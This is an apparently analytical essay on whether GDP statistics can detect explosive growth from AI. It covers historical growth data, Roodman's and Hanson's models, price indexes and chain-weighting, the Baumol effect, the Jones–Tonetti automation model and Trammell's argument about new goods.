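A forecaster using the same tenfold threshold would have announced a transformation in the 1660s, a century before the Industrial Revolution, and then missed the Industrial Revolution itself. At that time, growth in GDP per person rose from almost nothing to 0.84% a year as foreign trade expanded and London became the largest city in Europe. Economic historians call this a commercial revolution, and it faded after 1707.

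The low baseline caused the false alarm. When growth starts near zero, a small absolute change is a huge multiple, and a small error in the old rate alters that multiple enormously. Crafts and Mills put growth before 1663 between 0.00% and 0.06%, so the ratio could be as low as 14 or infinite. Gregory Clark, who estimated English incomes from wages and rents instead of output, found them no higher at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier. Today's world baseline of about 3% is much more certain, so a tenfold test is less sensitive to such errors. It also requires a far larger change than any Britain went through in one lifetime.

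### The price of light

Perhaps the conventional figures miss most of what happened. A price index that tracks candles can show that candles got cheaper, but it doesn't easily capture the gain from switching to light bulbs. The economist William Nordhaus studied this problem in the 1990s by measuring the price of light itself. He estimated how many lumen-hours (a lumen is a unit of visible light) people got for their money from wood fires, ancient oil lamps, candles, gas, kerosene and electric bulbs. For some of the oldest methods, he burned the fuel himself and measured the light with a meter.

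Conventional price indexes mismeasure price changes when one product replaces another. Suppose a dollar buys 100 lumen-hours of light from candles, and then gas lighting arrives and a dollar buys 1,000. The price of light has fallen by 90%, but a statistician who joins the gas series to the candle series at the changeover records no change from the switch, and afterwards tracks only the price of gas.

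These omissions add up over time. Nordhaus estimated that between 1800 and 1992 the conventional price of light rose by a factor of 900 to 1,600 relative to the true price, a gap of about 3.6 percentage points a year. Statisticians who deflated spending on light with the conventional index would understate growth in the amount of light by the same factor.

Light is an extreme case, and most spending goes on things that have changed less. Nordhaus therefore divided consumption into categories by how much technology had altered them and guessed the error in conventional measures for each. His corrections raised the increase in American real wages since 1800 from about 13-fold to between 40-fold and 190-fold, and the annual growth rate from 1.3% to between 1.9% and 2.8%. Over two centuries that makes a very large difference to living standards, but the growth rate is still about a tenth of what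 the 30% tests require.

The correction also makes little difference to the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Most of the improvement in lighting came later, with kerosene and electricity, and ordinary price indexes handle a fall in the price of an existing good, such as a cotton shirt, fairly well. So the new British figures may understate growth after 1850 more than growth before it. If so, correcting them would make the acceleration look even later than it does in Crafts and Mills's results.

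### World output before anyone measured it

Estimates of GWP before the nineteenth century are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose tables most researchers use, set subsistence income at $400 per person per year in 1990 prices. The series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people at that income, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. The population figures are rough. Some draw on censuses, such as those of ancient China and Rome, but the figures for earlier periods are largely informed guesses.

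The economist Bradford DeLong built another GWP series that goes back a million years. He used population estimates too, and inferred early incomes from population growth, reasoning that people near subsistence have more surviving children when they are better fed. His early GWP figures therefore contain little information beyond population.

The Black Death is a useful test of this method. According to Crafts and Mills, it cut English GDP by 27% but raised GDP per person by 36%, because the survivors had more land each. Together these changes imply that the population fell by about 46%. A series that assumes a fixed income per person would therefore have shown GDP falling by about 46%, and would not have shown the lasting rise in living standards. A method that infers income from population growth would have been even less accurate, since the population did not recover until the early seventeenth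 century.

DeLong also tried to allow for new goods. Drawing on Nordhaus, he assumed that income per person had risen four times as much since 1800 as conventional figures showed. He kept the modern level of output fixed, so the adjustment cuts estimated income per person in 1800 and earlier to a quarter of the conventional figure. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth since 1800 and makes the acceleration look sharper. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's version without the adjustment, so long-run charts may differ depending on which version they use.

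Roodman's figures, though based on crude data, imply that growth averaged about 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820 and 2.3% from 1820 to 2019, a ratio of about 45. Growth therefore easily passes a tenfold test that compares these two long eras, although it failed the test in the decades when Britain moved from one to the other. People who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution seem to have the difference between long eras in mind. Measuring that difference takes a century or so of data after the event, so the test can't provide a timely warning.

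### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted data like DeLong's with a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Each growth mode grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as the previous one. If another mode arrived with a similar jump, world output would double every 9 to 16 days. Two jumps are a weak basis for a forecast. The range also depends on the 6.3-year doubling time from Hanson's fitted curve, whereas actual GWP took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

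Roodman instead fitted a single process that speeds up as the economy grows. In his model,

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP and s is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Any value above zero gives the hyperbolic growth described earlier. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. AI Impacts found a similar relationship in DeLong's data, with the equivalent of B between 0.5 and 0.75.

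Roodman added random shocks with lasting effects, so that one lucky century changes all the later ones, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median simulation reached infinite output in 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the same projection to date a more modest event, a doubling of gross world product within a few years, which happens between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path. This would put transformative AI at around 2037 if it has to bring about growth that fast. The post recommends a significantly later date, because the model's predicted singularity has kept moving later in recent decades.

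The model also performs poorly on the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier growth. Since 1990, the model has instead overpredicted growth. Its median prediction for 2020 was about 7%, twice the average rate of the previous two decades. Resetting it to start from 3.5% moves the median date of the first year with 30% growth from 2043 to about 2075, and resetting it to 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, moves it to 2110 or later.

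In a 2020 review of this evidence, Ben Garfinkel objected that the early data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few separate jumps. Everyone agrees that growth is faster now than it was in 5000 BCE, but the accelerating model also requires that growth was already speeding up between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The figures for those millennia are too poor to confirm this. Growth may instead have fluctuated irregularly below some limit until industry removed it. Garfinkel also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions at different times. Averaging them into a smooth world curve hides these differences.

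Roodman accepted much of this and called the episodic view quite plausible. But he thought Garfinkel had focused too much on whether growth was proportional to output (B = 1), when any B above zero still produces explosive growth. He also argued that nobody can say which pattern fits better without specifying how random shocks enter the model. Few studies in this field do so, though his tried to. Finally, he argued that separate jumps are no more reassuring, since Hanson's modes lead to even faster growth than the hyperbolic curve.

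Garfinkel seems to be right about the data, because a method that cannot detect the effect of the Black Death on incomes cannot date a gradual acceleration in the first millennium. Roodman's last point also holds, but only as a reason to take another jump seriously. Two jumps in twelve thousand years provide almost no information about when the next one will come. GWP would be a more useful warning under steady acceleration, because growth should rise noticeably before it becomes explosive. With a jump, the new growth mode could start in a part of the economy too small to affect the total, as one did in cotton in the 1780s, and world figures would look ordinary until that part was large.

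### Steam, electricity and computers

Even a technology that eventually transforms production can take decades to affect the growth figures. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that until 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It added 0.20 points a year between 1830 and 1850. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a hundred years after the patent, and fell to 0.31 between 1870 and 1910. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that British industry got more of its power from water until about 1830. High-pressure engines, which also suited railways and ships, became widespread only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

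This history complicates Cotra's definition, which assumes full adoption wherever a technology is profitable. In 1780 steam was not profitable in most of the places where people later used it, so even full adoption would have changed little. Most of the delay was the time it took to improve the engine. A forecaster applying Cotra's definition to steam would have had to decide whether Watt's engine and the engines of 1860 were the same technology.

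Reorganising factories around electricity took longer than inventing the technology. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had built around a single steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, and at first they often replaced the engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and laying out the building to suit the flow of work. That often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to build one while the old one was still profitable. Productivity in American manufacturing accelerated in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

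David wrote in 1990 with computers in mind. Three years earlier the growth economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity had been growing about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, more slowly than before computers were common. The rate rose to nearly 3% in the decade after 1995, then fell again. The delay fits David's account, but even at its best, computing helped to add perhaps one and a half percentage points to productivity growth for about ten years.

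Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers are together barely visible in the long-run growth trend. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, and that you could hardly tell from a chart of it when any of these technologies arrived. Davidson likewise says that growth in GDP per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years.

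In Clancy's simple model, inventing new technologies requires a fixed set of tasks, and machines take over 1% of them each year. This frees 1% of the workers, who move to the remaining tasks. If ideas become harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Automation can then continue for a century and change most people's work without speeding up output growth.

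Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere before they brought much benefit. AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces more easily. No earlier technology could do this, so his claim can't be tested against the historical record. The two do agree that explosive growth requires automation to become much faster than in the past, or to reach every task. Until one of those things happens, a technology could advance quickly while national accounts show the same 2% growth as before.

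## How do price weights decide what real growth shows?

The economy of meals and gadgets described earlier grew 11.6% when measured at one year's prices and 9.2% at the next year's. That gap is a minor problem, but when one good becomes a thousand times cheaper, the choice of prices can make the same twenty years look like either explosive or ordinary growth.

### One economy, several growth rates

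Suppose an economy produces only haircuts and computing. Over twenty years, haircuts do not change, while computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper and people buy 1,000 times as much of it.

| | Year 0 quantity | Year 0 price | Year 20 quantity | Year 20 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 50 | $10 | 50 | $10 |
| Computing | 500 units | $1 | 500,000 units | $0.001 |

People spend $500 on computing and $500 on haircuts in both years, so nominal GDP stays at $1,000. Real GDP rises because there is far more computing and no fewer haircuts, but the size of the rise depends on how statisticians value the extra computing.

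A Laspeyres index values the quantities of both years at start-of-period prices:

(50 × $10 + 500,000 × $1) ÷ (50 × $10 + 500 × $1) = $500,500 ÷ $1,000 = 500.5

A Paasche index values them at end-of-period prices:

(50 × $10 + 500,000 × $0.001) ÷ (50 × $10 + 500 × $0.001) = $1,000 ÷ $500.50 = 2.0

So output either grew 500-fold or doubled, depending on which year's prices are used. People actually paid both sets of prices, but each fits only one end of the period. In year 0 computing was scarce, so people kept it for important jobs, and one more unit was worth $1 to them. Nobody would pay $1 for the 500,000th unit. The year 20 price undervalues the first few hundred units because it treats them as worth no more than the last.

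The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. Here it is √(500.5 × 1.998), or 31.6.

Chain-weighting shortens the periods. Statisticians calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years, using only those two years' prices, and multiply the results together. If computing improves at a steady pace, its quantity rises 41% a year and its price falls 29%. Each year's growth is then 20.6% at start-of-year prices and 17.1% at end-of-year prices, and the Fisher average is 18.9%. Twenty such years multiply output by 31.6. (The chained result matches the direct Fisher index here only because computing always takes half of spending. Usually the two differ somewhat.)

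| Method | Output in year 20 (year 0 = 1) | Average annual growth | Growth in first year | Growth in last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 prices throughout | 500.5 | 36.4% | 20.6% | 41.2% |
| Year 20 prices throughout | 2.0 | 3.5% | 0.04% | 17.1% |
| Chained Fisher index | 31.6 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

At year 0 prices, growth passes the 30% threshold in the fourth year and stays above it. At year 20 prices, growth never reaches the threshold and averages close to the world economy's current rate. Both fixed-price series accelerate even though computing improves at a constant rate, because computing's weight in them rises as its quantity grows. Only the chained series grows at a steady rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* illustrates this with a computer sector that grows 10% a year and always accounts for half of spending, so chained GDP grows at a constant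 5%.

### Why the United States adopted chain-weighting

Until the mid-1990s, BEA valued American output at the prices of a single base year, most recently 1987. Landefeld and Parker (1995), in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, explained why it was dropping this method. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices rise least or fall. A fixed base year therefore gives these goods too much weight in later years, which overstates growth, and too little weight in earlier years, which understates it.

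For a long time the bias was small enough to tolerate. It grew when food and energy prices swung sharply in the 1970s, and as computer prices kept falling while computer output soared. Steindel (1995), in *Chain-weighting*, also singled out the "spectacular fall in computer prices". Each time BEA moved the base year forward, it also had to revise decades of growth rates, which Landefeld and Parker described as rewriting economic history.

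Fixed 1987 price weights overstated growth in the years after 1987. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *Survey of Current Business Table of Contents* gives growth in the first quarter of 1995 as 2.7% with 1987 weights and 1.7% with chained weights, and in the second quarter as 1.1% and 0.5%. For years before 1987, the fixed weights understated growth. The San Francisco Fed reports that manufacturing output grew 1.7% a year from 1977 to 1987 at 1987 prices, but 2.7% when chained. After switching to chained weights, BEA raised its estimate of average GDP growth for 1959–94 by 0.2 points, to 3.2% a year, according to the *Survey of Current Business*.

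In a note accompanying Landefeld and Parker's article, Jack Triplett adds that nobody could observe real GDP even in principle, because statisticians must choose prices to add apples to oranges. He thought neither year's prices were more correct than the other's, which is why BEA averages the two results.

One drawback of chain-weighting is that the components of chained GDP no longer add up exactly to the total. Another is that a chained index can be path dependent, meaning that its final value depends on the order of changes as well as on the start and end points. Suppose that computing again becomes 1,000 times more plentiful, but people also lose interest in it, so that its share of spending drops from 50% to 5%. If the improvement comes before the change in taste, chained output rises about 32-fold. If the change in taste comes first, it rises only about 1.4-fold, although both histories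 begin and end with the same quantities and prices. This problem disappears, at least with short links, if tastes are fixed and preferences are homothetic, meaning that richer people buy the same goods in the same proportions as poorer people. These conditions may hold closely enough over a few years, but they probably don't over a technological transformation.

### Does real GDP mostly track the goods that changed least?

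John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that the choice of prices makes long-run growth curves nearly useless as evidence about technology (*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, 2021). American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet he guesses that the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it. If so, output measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

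He attributes this to statisticians' use of recent prices. He supposes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At today's prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, so the enormous increase in transistor production since then adds little to growth. Goods that are still expensive, such as housing, dominate the total. On this account, real GDP mostly tracks production of the goods that technology has changed least.

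Wentworth argues that a smooth output curve is almost no evidence of smooth technical change. He is answering a common argument that output will probably grow smoothly through AI because it did so through electricity, computers and the internet. The curve could stay smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because statisticians would recalculate growth at post-jump prices, and some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would be as hard to produce as before.

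Wentworth applies the same reasoning to the recent slowdown in growth. Between about the 1830s and the 1960s, even housing changed a great deal, with standardised lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing. Since then, rapid progress has been mostly in information technology. If GDP tracks the goods that change least, slower growth suggests that fewer industries are improving. Wentworth thinks GDP captures that kind of stagnation fairly well.

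But the American series in Wentworth's chart is chained, so it does not use one late year's prices. He acknowledges this in a disclaimer and says that he has experimented with chaining and expects much the same result. A reader's later review of the post cites a comment that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have also adopted chaining.

Chaining matters more than the disclaimer suggests. In the economy of haircuts and computing, output doubles when measured at late prices but rises 32-fold when chained. The claim about sudden jumps is even less accurate. Suppose computing takes only 2% of spending and keeps that share while its price falls by a factor of 1,000 and its quantity rises by the same factor. Spread over twenty years, this adds about 15% to chained GDP, or 0.7% a year. If it all happened between one year and the next, the Fisher index would rise 4.6-fold,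 because it gives equal weight to prices before and after the jump. Even if people bought only 30 times as much computing at the new price, measured GDP would rise about 26% that year. These figures would be hard to take seriously as estimates of welfare, but they would show a clear jump in GDP.

A weaker version of the argument holds. Chaining gives little weight to goods that people spend little on, and a good that gets much cheaper may become one of them. Wentworth notes that rapid growth in one sector would raise a chained series for a few years, until falling prices reduced the sector's weight. Computers seem to have followed this pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.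 At a weight of 3%, computing power that grew 40% a year would add only 1.2 percentage points to annual growth.

A good's weight depends on how people respond when it gets cheaper. If its price falls a thousandfold and people buy a thousand times as much, its share of spending stays the same, and so does its weight. A smooth chained curve therefore shows that progress has been steady on average across the things people spend money on. It shows very little about progress within a sector that takes 2% or 3% of spending, as AI would early in a takeoff.

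### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency of spending to shift towards goods whose productivity grows slowly, which pulls total growth down towards their rate. Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, the amount of computing people buy relative to haircuts rises by σ%.

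A standard way to model this combines the quantities of two goods, Y₁ and Y₂, into total output Y:

Y = (α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where α₁ and α₂ are constants for the importance of each good. In a competitive market, the spending share of good j is

s_j = α_j × (Y_j ÷ Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

and these shares are the weights in total growth.

If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and spending shares never change, as in the example above. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a good that grows faster than the total loses spending share. Its contribution to growth shrinks even though its quantity keeps growing. If σ is above 1, the fast-growing good eventually accounts for almost all spending. In the table, spending on haircuts and computing starts out equal, then the quantity of computing rises 1,000-fold while the quantity of haircuts stays the same.

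| Elasticity σ | Computing's final spending share | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 266 |
| 1 | 50% | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.00001% | 1.35 |

When σ is 0.5 and the increase in computing takes twenty years, computing grows 41% a year, but total growth falls from 17% in the first year to 1.3% in the tenth and 0.04% in the twentieth. Total growth falls because even infinite computing could at most double output.

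This slowdown is real, unlike the errors caused by a poorly chosen base year. If people need haircuts about as much as they need computing, unlimited computing leaves them only twice as well off, and a GDP series that showed a larger gain would be wrong. But someone who used GDP to measure computing power would wrongly conclude that computers had stopped improving.

### Automation when every task is a weak link

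Jones and Tonetti apply the same mathematics to the tasks that go into production. People or machines can perform each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. Most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole below 1, and in this model that elasticity is an upper limit for σ, which supports a low value. The falling income share of computers also fits a σ below 1.

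In their model, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × (machine productivity growth − human productivity growth)

Baseline growth covers both people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. In American private business, TFP grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital earned 35% of income on average, so nearly all the growth came from using machines.

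A further counterfactual keeps the list of automated tasks as it was in 1950, when about a third of tasks were automated, but lets the machines already doing those tasks improve at the same pace. As machines made those tasks cheaper, capital's share of income would have dropped almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. In this account, the Baumol effect limits the growth that better machines can produce on their own, and growth continued because firms kept moving more tasks from people to machines.

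The 87% depends on some uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each decade, and they describe the paper as preliminary. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. With σ at 0.1, the loss is at least 57%. In their January draft, which used a σ of 0.5, it was 134%, more than all the growth that took place. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Automation matters a great deal in most of these versions, but its exact share is very uncertain.

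For the future, they first work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If AI could instead do all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of GDP, output would rise by slightly less than a fifth with σ at 0.3 and would more than triple with σ at 0.75. The choice of σ matters more here than further AI progress on the automated tasks, because their productivity is already infinite in the formula.

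Their full model also lets automation speed up research, which leads to further automation. They run it with two rates of machine improvement.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine improvement minus human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
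| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private-business version, GDP looks the same for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. Someone watching GDP during that time could not tell whether growth would explode or fall to 0.5%. In the computer-industry version, growth must pass 30% before 2060 for income to become infinite by then, but in 2040 it is still only a third of the way there.

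When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it, the model's tendency to explode depends on a number Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (human productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current output growth

The automation rate is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In the model, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For private business, with human productivity growing 0.5% a year, output growing 3%, and an automation rate of 1.7%, Φ is just below 1. An automation rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, raises Φ to about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would also lift Φ for private business to about 1.3. Whether the model predicts explosive growth can therefore depend on σ, which economists know only roughly.

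Critics accept much of the mathematics but dispute the pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% it cites from the model's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. An AI that learned most of the remaining tasks within a few years would quickly meet that condition, but neither version of the model includes such an AI, because both base their speed of automation on past industries. The simulations are therefore good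 evidence that partial automation can leave GDP looking ordinary for decades, but much weaker evidence about how long automation will stay partial.

### Two attempted repairs

Since chained GDP can barely rise while some kinds of output grow explosively, a forecaster might try holding either prices or the set of goods constant. Wentworth concedes that GDP at 1960 prices would be a poor guide to welfare, but favours it as a measure of how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. By the same reasoning, GDP at today's prices would show how strange the future would look to us.

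This amounts to a Laspeyres index over a very long period, and it gives absurd results when one good becomes extremely cheap. In a comment on a post by the economist Philip Trammell, the physicist Jess Riedel gives the example of transistors. A transistor cost roughly $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes nearly a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At 1949 prices, a year's transistors would be worth about $10²⁴, more than eight billion times world output in 2025. (Riedel gives $10²⁷, but his inputs multiply to $10²⁴.) Total output measured this way would be about the same even if nothing else in the economy had changed since 1949.

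Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, also doubts that output valued at today's prices shows how strange an economy has become. He imagines the discovery of a much cheaper way to make caviar and the invention of a car that runs on it. If caviar costs $1,000 a kilogram today and each car burns a tonne a year, each driver would use $1 million of fuel a year at today's prices. A hundred million drivers would add $100 trillion to GDP, nearly doubling world output, though the streets would look about the same as before.

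Fixing the goods means asking how many copies of today's basket the future economy could buy. Statisticians would divide future nominal GDP by the cost of today's goods at future prices, which gives the Paasche index again. In the economy of haircuts and computing, people spend $1,000 in year 20, when the year 0 basket costs $500.50, so they can buy about two baskets. Riedel points out that the good whose production grows most slowly eventually determines the growth rate, so the Baumol effect limits this measure at least as much as it limits GDP.

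A fixed-basket measure can do even worse, because the basket includes goods that people may no longer want. Imagine that, relative to income, 99% of today's basket becomes 1,000 times cheaper, while the other 1%, which is handmade, becomes 100 times more expensive. The whole basket then costs 0.99 ÷ 1,000 + 0.01 × 100, almost exactly what it did before. Measured growth would be about zero even if everyone had willingly stopped buying the handmade goods. Chained GDP avoids this because it drops goods from the calculation as people stop buying them.

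Riedel concludes that every index must depend on what people want, and that anyone interested in energy use or the settlement of other planets should measure those directly. He still expects advanced AI to produce rapid growth in real GDP, provided that some people have ambitions they can always advance with more resources. Slow growth would suggest to him that people's wants are stranger than they seem. Trammell also thinks fast growth is more likely than not, but he is less willing to rely on past patterns of demand, because the technology that automates today's production could also introduce new goods.

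## Could new goods keep GDP growth slow after full automation?

Under full automation, machines can do every productive task, including making more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks in production, so they find it hard to construct a scenario in which growth would not become explosive. Philip Trammell has constructed one in which machines make rapidly growing quantities of everything people buy today, but also make new kinds of goods possible. If people shift their spending to new goods whose output grows slowly, real GDP growth can stay low or even fall while everyone becomes better off.

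He published a short version in February 2025, in the post that Jess Riedel commented on, and a fuller version in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026). The problem he describes would remain even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly, because it comes from how real growth combines goods into one number.

### When real growth tracks how well off people are

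Real GDP works well as a measure of prosperity if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions. Economists can represent such preferences by a utility function U with constant returns, so doubling the quantity of every good doubles U. U only ranks collections of goods, so doubling it does not mean that people feel twice as happy.

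Suppose for simplicity that people consume everything they produce. Real growth is then

g = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

where sᵢ is the spending share of good i and gᵢ is the growth rate of its quantity. People adjust their purchases until each good's price is proportional to its marginal utility Uᵢ, the extra utility from one more unit. If xᵢ is the quantity of good i, its spending share is therefore

sᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ Uⱼxⱼ

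When U has constant returns, the sum on the right equals U itself, a result known as Euler's theorem. Substituting it into the growth formula gives

g = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ ÷ U

Since xᵢgᵢ is the amount added to good i, the sum is the total gain in utility. Real GDP growth therefore equals the growth rate of U. For example, if U is the square root of food times clothing, people always spend half their money on each, so if food grows 4% and clothing 2%, both real GDP and U grow 3%. The order of events doesn't matter, because U depends only on the quantities people have now.

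Both conditions are necessary. Suppose tastes differ, with half the population buying only wine and the other half only bread. In one history, the wine drinkers receive 90% of all income in the year when wine output grows 10%, and the bread eaters receive 90% in the next year, when bread output grows 10%. GDP grows 9% in each year, or 18.8% in total. In another history, each group receives only 10% of income in the year when output of its good grows, so GDP grows 1% a year, or 2% in total. If incomes are equal before and after, both histories start and end with the same people consuming the same goods, and they differ only in which group was rich in each year.

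Actual preferences are not homothetic either. A starving person spends a far larger share of their budget on basic calories than Elon Musk does. In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell gives the example of a medieval nomad whose only good is horses. A million horses are 100,000 times as much consumption as ten, but perhaps no number of horses is as good as what a middle-class American can buy today. Any index that doubles when the herd doubles, and assigns a finite value to the American's purchases, will rank a large enough herd above them.

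### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example begins with an economy that produces only food, and food output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets. Once people have a reasonable supply of them, the quantity grows 1% a year. GDP growth becomes an average of 5% and 1%, weighted by spending, and it falls towards 1% because people spend a growing share of their money on music.

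The example depends on a limit to how much utility anyone can get from one good. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, illustrate this with Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available in 1836 would not have saved him. Trammell's utility function for a quantity c of one good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ), with θ greater than 1

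where ū is the upper limit and the constant c̄ makes utility zero when c is zero. Total utility is the sum across goods. Choosing θ = 2 and ū = 1 gives the simple formula u(c) = c ÷ (1 + c).

These preferences are not homothetic, because scaling two bundles by the same factor can reverse their ranking. One unit of food and no music gives a utility of 0.5, while a tenth of a unit of each gives only 0.18. With 100 times as much of everything, the food alone gives 0.99, while ten units of each good give 1.82.

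The table applies this formula to an economy that has 10 units of food and 1 unit of string quartets in year 0.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Food's spending share | GDP growth | Utility | Utility without quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 25% | 2.0% | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 27 | 1.2 | 12% | 1.5% | 1.51 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 115 | 1.6 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,315 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.73 | 0.999 |

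GDP grows by a factor of about 3.5 over the century. Without quartets, it would have grown by a factor of about 131, even though people would have been worse off every year and could never have reached a utility of 1.

If statisticians captured the whole benefit of the arrival of quartets as the quantity rose from zero to one unit, chained GDP would rise about tenfold in this example. But that gain would happen only once, and the slower growth afterwards would cancel it in about 65 years.

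The example also shows that real GDP can depend on the path an economy takes, even if tastes never change. Suppose that after several centuries people forget how to play string quartets. They then have only food, and exactly as much of it as if nobody had invented quartets. Yet their real GDP is lower than it would have been without the invention, because it grew slowly while they had the music and fell when they lost it.

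### A good that doubles every year while GDP grows 1.5%

Trammell's 2025 post applies the idea to full automation, using a model with two goods and utility ln(x₁) + x₂. Each extra unit of good 1 adds less utility than the one before, while each extra unit of good 2 adds 1.

| Period | Good 1 | Good 2 | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | grows 2% a year to 1 unit | not yet invented | 2% |
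| Years 0–16 | stays at 1 unit | grows from 0 to 66 units | 30% |
| After year 16 | doubles every year | stays at 66 units | 1.5% |

In year 0, a new technology automates production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible. Productivity in both then grows 30% a year, and the two goods cost the same. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. By year 16, total output is 67 units.

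Productivity in making good 2 then stops growing, and productivity in making good 1 starts doubling every year. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its marginal utility halves, and so does its price. People therefore keep spending the same amount on it, 1/67 of their total spending. Its 100% growth adds 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5%, to GDP each year. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would be doubling every year.

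Trammell puts the change at year 14 instead of year 16, but output growing 30% a year takes 16 years to multiply by 67. After 14 years it has multiplied by only 39, and GDP would then grow 2.5% after the change instead of 1.5%. The 1.5% figure also weights growth by spending shares at the start of the year. A Fisher index, which BEA uses, would give about 1.1%, because the price of good 1 halves during the year. None of this affects his conclusion.

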